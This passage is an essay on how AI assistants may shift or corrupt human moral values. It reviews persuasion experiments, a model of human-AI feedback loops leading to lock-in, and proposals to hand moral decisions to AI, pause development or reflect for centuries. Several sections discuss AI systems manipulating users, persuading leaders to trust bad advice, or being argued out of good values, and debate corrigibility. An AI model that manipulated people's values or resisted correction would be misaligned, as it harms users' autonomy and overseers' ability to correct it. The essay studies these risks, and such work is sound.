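In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work suggesting that chatbots can shift political views without such instructions. Lyu's chatbots influenced opinions about policies they never mentioned, but Lyu's team had deliberately made each chatbot one-sided. Researchers still don't know how much an ordinary assistant changes the moral views of people who simply ask it for help.

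An experiment on unintended influence would have to be large. The ten-month follow-up had 2,782 participants, and its estimate of 1.9 points had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If unintended influence were half as strong, a study of that size could easily miss it. Measuring it with the same relative precision would take about four times as many people, roughly 11,000.

Such a study would also have to measure more than opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend a year or more using either an ordinary assistant or one that declines to give moral verdicts. At the end, they could present new dilemmas, so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer, and look at behaviour such as giving or volunteering.

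To detect corruption of values rather than mere change, the researchers would need to ask participants at the start what kind of reflection they would accept as fair. A year later, participants could reflect under those conditions, with the best arguments on each side and a record of their earlier views, and say whether they endorsed the changes in their values. If users of the ordinary assistant rejected their changes much more often than the other group, that would be evidence of corruption.

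Testing whether sound arguments are more persuasive is easier, because it doesn't require agreement about ethics. Researchers could take a valid moral argument, insert a step that doesn't follow, and see whether the flawed version persuades as many people as the original. They would have to explain the error to participants afterwards, which seems feasible given how well corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments.

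Even a year-long trial could miss influence that spreads between people, because the comparison group might pick up the same changes from friends, teachers and colleagues who used ordinary assistants.

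## A study of AI and people learning from each other

An assistant's influence on one user can spread to other people because developers train new models on what users write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

Suppose most people in a country think that adult children should take their elderly parents into their homes. A company trains a model on their writing and on their ratings of its answers, so its answers tend to favor the same view. A woman who is undecided asks the model what she owes her father. She comes away more certain that she should take him in and says so online, and the company trains its next model on text that includes her post. The post counts as one more person's opinion, although it partly repeats the previous model's answer. The next undecided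 user gets a slightly firmer answer, even though nobody has learned anything new about what children owe their parents.

Experiments on AI persuasion support the claim that models influence people, but there is much less evidence about the whole loop, in which people and models influence each other. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift opinions without anyone intending it. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. They largely moved towards its position, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Some people resist. One participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reread the question after the AI disagreed and decided that their original answer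 was the more moral one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Three neighbours wonder whether a care home mistreats its residents. They start at even odds, and each has independently seen something that makes mistreatment twice as likely as not. Together their evidence supports odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent confidence.

Now suppose an AI collects their opinions and reports 8 to 1. Each neighbour treats the report as independent evidence and combines it with her own 2 to 1 to get 16 to 1. The AI collects the three new opinions, treats them as independent too, and reports 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 to 1. That is more than 99.9 per cent confidence, although nobody has returned to the care home to gather new evidence.

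The neighbours' observations might have been misleading by chance. If they had pooled their evidence correctly, three equally strong observations pointing the other way would have brought them back to even odds. A neighbour who combines her own evidence with the AI's second report is at 8,192 to 1, so she would need thirteen such observations to get back to even odds.

Distrust can stop the growth. If each neighbour counted the AI's reports at a quarter of their face value, her odds would level off at 16 to 1. She would still be too confident, but new evidence could change her mind.

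### The condition for a false belief

The model in Qiu and colleagues has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate a number μ. In every round each agent makes a measurement with a random error of variance σ². Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, represents confidence. After t rounds, an agent's own evidence has precision p(t) = t/σ². Each agent also has an overall belief that takes in what others report, with precision q:

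q<sub>AI</sub>(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N − 1) λ<sub>1</sub> q<sub>person</sub>(t)

q<sub>person</sub>(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ<sub>2</sub> q<sub>AI</sub>(t)

λ<sub>1</sub> is the AI's trust in each person, which represents how strongly training follows users' opinions, and λ<sub>2</sub> is each person's trust in the AI. An agent with a trust of 1 takes reported confidence at face value, and one with lower trust discounts it. The agent's overall belief is an average of its own evidence and the reports, weighted by these precisions.

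Confidence that travels from people to the AI and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on μ. If

(N − 1) λ<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>2</sub> > 1,

the echoed confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, and the probability that overall beliefs converge on μ is zero. A similar result holds when trust varies from person to person and changes slowly.

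Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak, since with 101 agents it holds whenever both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. With millions of users, it looks almost impossible to avoid. But the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If training follows the average user, so that λ<sub>1</sub> is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ<sub>2</sub> > 1, and people would have to take the AI's reports at more than face value for it to hold.

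The theorem also shows only that the final belief is wrong, and the error could be small. With 101 agents, equal trust in both directions and a factor of 1.1, the equations imply that the group's final belief typically differs from μ by about 2 per cent of the usual error in a single measurement. The difference is this small because the early rounds already average over many people, whose random errors largely cancel out.

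The loop's effect on later evidence is more worrying. With the same settings, each round counts for about 5 per cent less than the one before, so round 100 gets less than 1 per cent of the weight of round 1. This does little harm if the early evidence was fair, but if it was biased, as slaveholders' evidence about slavery presumably was, better evidence found later would hardly matter.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a more qualified conclusion. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her contacts' beliefs with the output of an AI whose makers keep retraining it on everyone's current beliefs. People in this model end up agreeing even without the AI, so the researchers ask whether the AI brings their shared belief closer to what all the initial evidence supports.

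The answer depends on how fast the AI is retrained. Some ways of weighting the training data improve learning across a broad range of social networks if retraining is slow enough, but practically none do if it is too fast, because the AI is then trained mostly on beliefs it has just influenced. Local systems, each trained on one community or topic, improve learning in every case studied, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed on at least one topic. On this account, developers could reduce the danger considerably by retraining more slowly and on narrower data, though they have commercial reasons not to do either.

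### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language by having a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The authority saw the group's beliefs and reported a combined view, and each simulated person then updated their own. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum. One was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

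A larger model scored every belief between 0 and 1. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two opposed camps with an average score near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all scored around 0.9. Beliefs on the other topics also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held over eight runs. In one exchange, an agent thought Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. After the authority praised her resilience, the agent agreed that resilience justified her decision.

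The prompts probably explain part of this result. They described the authority as an expert, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and required agents to take an unambiguous stance and never call the issue complex. Real people can stay undecided or encounter new facts, and Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include new evidence. The agents' agreement shows that the loop can work in language, but their extremism may come from the prompts.

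### A year of real conversations

The real data come from WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website giving access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They had AI models extract about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and pick out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. An algorithm arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ones such as "prenatal checkup" at the bottom and broad clusters above them.

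Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and C is the number in that cluster. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated and 0 means that they are identical.

Even a small amount of repetition lowers this score substantially. Suppose that in a tree of a million concepts, 99 per cent of pairs are completely unrelated and 1 per cent are the same concept twice. The score is then 0.33, and it falls to 0.28 if the repeats double to 2 per cent. So a few popular subjects could lower the score sharply even if the rest of the conversation stayed as varied as before.

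Qiu and colleagues found that, over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. It did at all three switches with enough data, and each change was statistically significant on the main measure. They consider the evidence strong for two of the switches and ambiguous for the third, where the result depended on the measure.

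This test detects a bend in the trend but gives little indication of how much diversity people lost. A second analysis, which gives a better idea of the size of the loss, followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, the date, their language and other factors. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations, calculated from the variation left after those controls.

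| Measure of diversity | Change per version update | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main measure, value-laden concepts | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Spread over topics, value-laden | −0.11 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Main measure, all concepts, automated use removed | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Main measure, all concepts | −0.03 | 0.50 |

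A change of a tenth of a standard deviation is small, though it could add up over many updates. Only two of the six estimates are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the estimate for the main measure just misses it.

The switches might also have reduced diversity without any loop. If a new version refused more political questions, for example, users would learn to stop asking them. Or a better version might have attracted repetitive work that people had previously done elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues assume, but don't show, that OpenAI trained each version on more recent user data, and they say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, which could settle the question. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

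### From fewer topics to moral error

The WildChat measures record which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A hundred users who all discuss euthanasia would score very low on diversity even if half wanted to ban it and half to legalise it. Another hundred could discuss a hundred different subjects and bring the same prejudice to each. So the drop in diversity, even if the loop caused it, doesn't show that people's moral opinions became more alike.

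A widely shared view can be right. Most societies now agree that slavery is wrong, and few people would want more diversity of opinion about it. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes and stays dominant, which is a weaker condition than being practically impossible to change. Lock-in of this kind would be a moral catastrophe only if the dominant view were badly wrong and also resisted correction.

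The formal model seems to supply the resistance, but it assumes a correct answer μ that everyone can keep measuring without bias. A moral realist can accept that there is a correct answer, but it is less clear what an unbiased measurement would be in ethics, since moral intuitions come partly from the culture whose errors they are supposed to reveal. For an idealising subjectivist, there may be no single μ, because each person's idealised values could differ. The loop would then do harm by pulling people towards values that suit someone else.

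### Are AI users' values becoming more alike?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. They asked 200 Americans to advise people in real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Three-quarters of the participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how well various descriptions of people's values matched their own.

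The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests, relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading did. Most of the change was in how much they valued self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI.

Participants moved in the same direction but did not detectably converge on the same ranking of values. With 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest convergence. Participants' advice didn't become detectably more alike either, even though it reused words and ideas from their own conversations. By the last task, however, people who had talked to an AI varied less than the comparison group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, partly because the comparison group had become more varied.

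This result shows a weakness in using diversity to detect value corruption. If everyone in a society became slightly more selfish, the differences between them could stay the same, so researchers who tracked only diversity could miss the change.

The evidence on culture is mostly about people's writing and models' answers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance moved non-Western users' writing towards Western conventions unless they asked for something else, and many audits that found Western values in commercial models' answers. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that such models make people's thinking, as well as their language, more alike. But that is an opinion article, and adopting a Western essay style is quite different from adopting Western views on what children owe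 their parents.

### Would competing assistants keep disagreement alive?

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, all three companies' models shifted users' priorities in nearly the same direction, perhaps partly because the models had identical instructions. If assistants from different companies instead gave different moral advice, their users might keep one another's errors in check.

Researchers disagree about how similar models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of that paper's main results and concluded that the results don't establish its claim. The 2025 paper had used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, so much of the similarity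 came from answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that some models express different values in different languages, while people's preferences vary within each of the five countries it surveyed.

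The lock-in model gives a rough idea of how much competition could help. In the earlier case, 100 people and one AI had a factor of 1.1, just enough for lock-in. If two companies serve 50 people each and learn only from their own customers, the factor for each falls to 0.55, and both groups find the truth. But if both companies train on everything that all 100 people write, the factor returns to 1.1 and competition doesn't prevent lock-in. With millions of users, even companies that kept their data separate could easily be above the threshold.

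Customers may also choose assistants that agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their views and found them more trustworthy. In the model, greater trust raises the factor. People who chose assistants that agreed with them could split into several camps, each locked into a different error, while the population as a whole still looked diverse.

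## The proposal to hand moral questions to AI systems

The main alternative to waiting is to use AI for moral and philosophical work now, since AI systems might find moral mistakes as well as spread them. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did and will probably speed up philosophical progress significantly.

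Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, would go much further. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants the systems to consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, which he thinks would be much better than locking in present values. On a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation where he was a visiting scholar, he discussed how this might happen. Voters could elect an AI to office, states could give digital minds political rights, or people could leave more and more decisions to AI systems.

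### Three positions and what they assume

In an online debate, a commenter agreed with Wei Dai that a pause would be best and wanted to know what to do if there wasn't one. The commenter asked William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, which of three positions he held.

"Improve AI and hope" is the pessimistic position. Its supporters accept that asking aligned AI about ethics and acting on the answers has a real chance of ending in moral catastrophe. They think a sane world would pause AI development, but they don't expect a pause, so they would try to speed up AI's progress in philosophy.

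"Divide and trade" would give everyone a share of the reachable universe to use almost as they like, and help them make moral trades, in which people with different values exchange concessions. For example, a woman who cares about animals might give her neighbour some of her resources if he agrees never to farm animals on his share.

Supporters of "let AI decide" think corrupted human values matter less if ordinary people won't be making the important decisions. They would train AI systems to match the best human philosophers on the questions philosophers already discuss. They see no reason to expect such systems to make more mistakes than people on unfamiliar questions.

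| Position | What it has to assume |
| --- | --- |
| Improve AI and hope | A pause is out of reach, developers can speed up AI's progress in philosophy relative to its other abilities, and people can recognise that progress and will act on it |
| Divide and trade | Aligned AI won't corrupt its users, something like idealising subjectivism is true, and most people would use vast power in ways they would endorse on reflection |
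| Let AI decide | Skill on familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones, human conclusions have no special authority, and nobody bends the systems to their own ends |

"Divide and trade" relies heavily on what ordinary people would do with their power. The commenter asked whether there was more than a 25 per cent chance that they would optimise the universe for more or less random values, an outcome not very different from an AI takeover. Trade also protects only those whom somebody is willing to pay to protect. If a man filled his share with suffering minds and nobody offered him enough to stop, trade would not help them. The proposal allows for "obvious caveats", which would presumably forbid this, but people would first have to agree on the caveats, which is itself a moral question.

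MacAskill's views in an interview from the same year don't exactly match any of the three. He expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions, and says a handful of AI companies currently determine how the systems will make those decisions (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). He wants AI to help users reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view, and he wants power to stay widely distributed because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflection.

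The commenter also asked Dai how he would spend a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if there were no pause. Dai answered that good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy, since people seem to be terrible at both. If he had a strategically competent AI whose answers he could trust, he would ask it what questions he should be asking. He said such an AI might also help persuade leaders and the public to trust good advice. But an AI that could do this could probably persuade them to trust bad advice too.

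### Who can tell whether philosophy has improved?

Dai's main objection to this use of AI is that people can assess philosophical progress only with their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI to satisfy that judgement than to make real progress. He thinks the approach could backfire badly, especially because people tend to be overconfident.

In the January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains why the problem may be worse in philosophy than elsewhere. Nobody can check a long-range forecast today, but researchers can grade the same forecaster on predictions about next month. Philosophers never get this kind of feedback in ethics, because they can find out where opinion has settled but not whether the settled opinion is right.

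Dai also worries about the number of arguments. Every argument has counterarguments, which have their own. If each had only five, there would be nearly ten million chains of argument ten steps deep. AI could explore far more of these than people can, but it might pursue the wrong ones, and nobody would have time to read the results. Philosophers who have read the same literature already reach different conclusions. Dai expects that many people will be tempted to let AI systems draw the conclusions for them.

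In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways round the difficulty. One, which he calls the escalating ladder, relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they could write. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning rather than their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

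Mistakes could accumulate on the way up. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance at each step that the graders reward better philosophy rather than philosophy that merely looks better, and that nobody later repairs a bad step. The chance of twenty good steps in a row is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

If each step has a 99 per cent chance of going right, the chance that 20 steps all go right is 0.82. These figures are invented, and people might well catch some mistakes, but after a bad step the mistake would have shaped the graders too. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case the steps could lead to different conclusions.

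Under the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. Instead of grading the systems' philosophy, they would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

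However, two systems could forecast elections and prove theorems perfectly but start from different moral intuitions, and these tests couldn't tell them apart. One might assume that a parent should favour her own children, and the other that everyone's children count equally. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and a reader on Forethought's site was sympathetic to a related objection, that methods which work on checkable questions may fail on others. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan seems to get about as close to the right answers as anyone can. If so, it may be the best way to use AI for philosophy, but it could still be worse than waiting.

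He would also trust conclusions that very different systems agreed on. That is sensible if the systems' errors are independent. But AI systems trained only on Roman writings would probably agree that slavery was acceptable, however much their designs differed.

Another reader predicted that a superintelligence would reject moral realism and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog would refuse to believe it. Anyone who hands moral questions to an AI will eventually have to decide whether to accept an answer they disagree with. People gain little by asking if they reject every such answer, but they have no defence against a mistaken one if they accept them all.

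### Would matching the best philosophers be enough?

Supporters of "let AI decide" can reply that AI would be an improvement even if it didn't solve philosophy and only matched the best human philosophers. It would work much faster than they do, and the people who would otherwise decide are political leaders and company executives, who are not the best philosophers and would probably be in a hurry. The commenter also claims that today's Claude reasons better about philosophy, and starts from better values, than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, though this is an opinion, not a test result. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks that even if AI systems failed to find the right answers, they would probably come closer than people.

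This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal process of reflection that nobody is going to carry out. But Dai pointed out that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, and asked whether anyone knew what Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, tells Musk about philosophy. A leader who can choose the adviser and phrase the question still has a lot of influence over the answer, so the comparison with leaders favours AI only if they give up control. Leaders' mistakes are also easier to outlast, because a bad leader eventually loses office or dies, while copies of one AI system could repeat the same error everywhere for as long as people used them.

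Whether matching the best philosophers is enough also depends on metaethics. If moral realism is true, an AI that reasons well may be right even when it reaches conclusions no human would reach, but if idealising subjectivism is true, an equally clever AI could be wrong because people wouldn't endorse its conclusions on reflection. That is why Carlsmith writes about "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy.

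Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose people want to know whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. Their existing moral practices might support more than one answer, depending on how they extend them. There may be no objectively correct way to extend them, but people can still care whether an AI does it their way, even if they can't describe that way. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising it in a particular culture. Carlsmith admits that different people might want different kinds of upbringing.

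He distinguishes an AI's ability to do this kind of philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects advanced systems to get the ability eventually, because a superintelligence would know how people extend their concepts. The harder task is making sure a system reasons that way when it acts. If so, a system's excellent philosophy essays would be weak evidence about how it would use power.

Dai is less sure that AI will be able to answer moral questions well, because he sees no clear reason why a system that is superhuman at other things must also be good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 per cent that the world could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One of his arguments is that people gained some philosophical insight even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and developers could aim for that insight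 directly. But he allows that reflection might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, in which case a system that started with mistaken beliefs could remain wrong.

### How good AI systems are at philosophy now

The recent evidence discussed here is mostly personal impressions. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. MacAskill says that ChatGPT Pro has helped him enormously with formal philosophy, including with mathematical parts, otherwise beyond his training, of a theory about the value of different populations.

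MacAskill's experience concerns the part of philosophy that is easiest to check. A reader can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but cannot verify in the same way that the axioms describe what is valuable. AI could therefore make moral theories much more rigorous without making them more likely to be true.

The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised an *AI Philosophy Competition*, funded by Forethought, to learn more about what AI can do. Entrants may submit up to three original essays, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves.

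The rules allow some human guidance, so a winning essay may be good partly because of the entrant. One commenter predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch faults that AI companies will soon fix anyway. The competition also has Dai's problem, because it will measure how good the essays seem to expert readers. Still, experts are harder to impress than the average user pressing a thumbs-up button, and it would be useful to know if the essays didn't even seem good to them.

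Carlsmith suggests other kinds of evidence. He is especially interested in examples of people having to apply a principle to a new case in practice, rather than defending a theory in an academic paper. He would also let AI systems reflect on their values, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting, so that researchers could see where reflection leads before anyone relies on it.

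### Arguments that could change an AI's values

An AI that takes moral arguments seriously could be argued out of good values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which might have this effect. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some or all of our values but doesn't track moral truth, so we have no justification for those values.

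Dale and Saad compare this with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers use such arguments only against particular attitudes, such as favouring our own species, while others use them against moral beliefs in general.

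These arguments can change an AI's values even if they are unsound. Hiding them probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered across the material that AI systems learn from. An AI that noticed the arguments were missing might even conclude that people had hidden them because they would justify changing its values. If developers trained an AI to accept every argument of this kind, it would quickly lose the values they wanted it to have.

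Training an AI to accept only the good arguments is also risky. Suppose it learns to give up favouring humans because that attitude grew out of tribal loyalty. It might then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. It could also apply the argument to its own values, since they came from human trainers, who often influence others in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

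Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because the wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while even the right one wouldn't fix a dangerous system. This conflicts with Bentham's Bulldog's hope for AI systems whose values shift as they reflect. If Williams is right that present societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe, an AI that is very reluctant to change its values could help to prolong it. Dale and Saad would rely on human overseers to correct such a system later, but the overseers would have to recognise the moral error without the help people hoped to get from AI.

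Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They describe a small test with three copies of GPT-4, one utilitarian, one committed to moral rules and one that follows common sense. Researchers would give the copies invented evidence that evolution produced the belief that premature death is bad, independently of any objective moral facts. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If killing requires a unanimous vote, one sensible member could prevent it.

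The protection depends on the members having different weaknesses. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a disastrous argument, all three would accept it one time in a thousand. If they shared a weakness, they could all accept it one time in ten. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the approach loses much of its appeal when doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. Doing nothing is also dangerous during an ongoing moral catastrophe. A parliament that needed unanimity to abolish slavery would have kept it legal as long as one member defended it.

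### Dickens's dilemma

Michael Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) that people can't put off moral questions until after they have built an aligned superintelligence. If its values are fixed, they need the answers before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can answer them later with its help, but it will serve whoever controls it. The first person with access could use it to take over the world, and if everyone had access, some people would do enormous harm. Dickens therefore favours a global moratorium on superintelligence, although he is not certain that campaigning for one is the best use of effort.

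The problem with fixed values might be less severe if people gave AI a fixed method for answering moral questions instead of fixed answers. Dickens mentions coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He thinks something like this may be the best option for an AI with fixed values, but says no AI developer is working on it. People would also have to choose the method, and Dale and Saad note that a sweeping debunking argument would undermine that choice along with every other moral judgement.

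One commenter thought Dickens had presented a false choice, because a superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs and other terrible acts yet still let people change its values through a legitimate process in which many parties have to agree. If twelve governments had to approve every change, for example, the AI would refuse to help a president cancel an election but would accept a new animal welfare policy that all twelve supported. Society as a whole could then correct the AI without any small group being able to seize it.

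Dickens replied that this AI would still have some fixed values, and that because people could never change them, they would need to understand the consequences very well. He doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI refuse power grabs while remaining corrigible in every other way. He also cited Max Harms's argument that complete corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values, because narrowly missing it does less damage. Harms is mainly concerned with AI killing everyone, while Dickens fears that a near miss on values could leave people permanently stuck in a bad or mediocre future.

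The example of the twelve governments supports part of Dickens's reply. If the governments can change the rule about who votes, they might vote to exclude everyone else permanently. If they can't, an arrangement that seemed fair in 2030 could last forever. But fixing a rule for making changes leaves far more open to revision than fixing a complete morality, and many countries function under constitutions that are hard to amend. Dickens has shown that the middle way carries some risk of lock-in, but he hasn't shown that the risk is as great as with fixed values. The commenter also supports a pause, or at least a significant slowdown, so the two disagree mainly about what would be possible without one.

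Requiring signatures from twelve governments is a good defence against one tyrant, but a much weaker one if all twelve take advice from the same AI system and it has gradually changed what they think is right.

Another commenter argued that solving alignment would leave a power struggle rather than a philosophical problem. He defined alignment as an AI doing what its owner would want after full reflection. On this view, the AI will care about animals if its owner does, and a superintelligence will find moral truths if they exist. People would only have to give the first system the right values. Dickens answered that there is "basically zero chance" of good people winning such a struggle, because power-hungry people would win it first. Dai objected that a superintelligence might be poor at philosophy, and that people can make moral errors even if moral realism is false. The commenter's definition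 assumes that the AI can already work out what people would want on reflection, but an intent-aligned AI might only do what they want now.

### Handing over in stages

Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to demand solutions to all these problems in advance. People have always had to act without knowing where their choices would eventually lead, and he doesn't think advanced AI changes that. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Developers could first build systems that follow instructions and avoid such obvious wrongs, then use them to work out how to handle subtler questions. This would make the task more manageable, but it doesn't address Dickens's concern about who gives the instructions.

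Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, because the systems people use for the early stages may already be able to manipulate them. An AI can't always ask people what counts as manipulation, since the situation may be too complex to explain or there may not be enough time.

Asking also has the problem Dai raised in 2018, that explaining a moral question can influence the answer. Suppose an AI asks a minister whether it may tell her a moving story about one patient to win her support for a health policy. She may say yes if the AI describes the story as a vivid illustration and no if it describes it as emotional pressure. An AI that could predict both replies would have to decide which description was fair before asking.

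## The proposal to reflect for centuries before irreversible decisions

People could spend much longer working through moral questions themselves instead of asking AI for the answers. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only then make decisions it can't reverse. They call the middle stage the long reflection.

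### Safety, then reflection, then action

Ord sets out the plan in his book *The Precipice* and explains it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He says that a well-coordinated humanity would deal with existential risks and set up safeguards against future ones before deciding how to use its resources. Existential risks threaten extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a global tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Ord puts the total risk this century at about one in six. The reflection would begin once the risk was low and likely to stay low, a condition he calls existential security.

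Some arithmetic explains why safety comes first. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years would be

(5/6)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.000000012,

or about one in 80 million. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over the same period, people would have to reduce it to about one in 10,000 per century.

MichaelA (2020) collected early statements of the idea in *Quotes about the long reflection* and later added passages from Ord's book. Ord says that ordinary life and progress in most fields would continue during the reflection, which he compares to the Renaissance. Bold steps that could lock in a large part of humanity's future, such as settling other galaxies or redesigning human biology, would have to wait until people were confident enough in the general direction, though they wouldn't need a complete moral theory. Ord hesitates to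 ban even deliberate extinction forever, in the unlikely case that humanity one day concludes it would be for the best. He would rather delay that choice or require a large supermajority for it.

The suggested durations vary widely. Ord proposes centuries or more. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he mentioned a million years.

Both think the stakes justify the wait. MacAskill compares the reflection to the time someone spends thinking before choosing a career. Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion years, and if that span were an eighty-year life, 10,000 years would be about seven hours and a million years about a month. If lost time were the only downside, a 10,000-year reflection would be worthwhile as long as it raised the expected value of the future by more than about one part in 100,000. This calculation takes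 the impersonal view and leaves out deaths during the delay, which Nick Bostrom has modelled.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks the argument for leaving moral questions to later generations is weaker for people who care mainly about preventing suffering. He reasons that if careful altruists end up in control of the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. The worst suffering probably lies in futures where something goes wrong before anyone gets to reflect. Gloor accepts that later generations would know more and could still prevent some harm, but he thinks this matters less than supporters of the argument suppose.

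### How a pause before superintelligence differs

In MacAskill's 2018 account, the reflection would take place after developers had learned to control AI. People who want a pause for moral reasons want some of it to happen earlier. MacAskill (2018) proposed that AI systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to simply tell the AI to work out what was right and do it.

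But if Wei Dai is right that helpful AI could corrupt human values, this order has a serious flaw, because people might have relied on persuasive assistants for decades before the reflection began and would bring any corrupted values with them. A pause would let them start reflecting before AI had influenced them so much.

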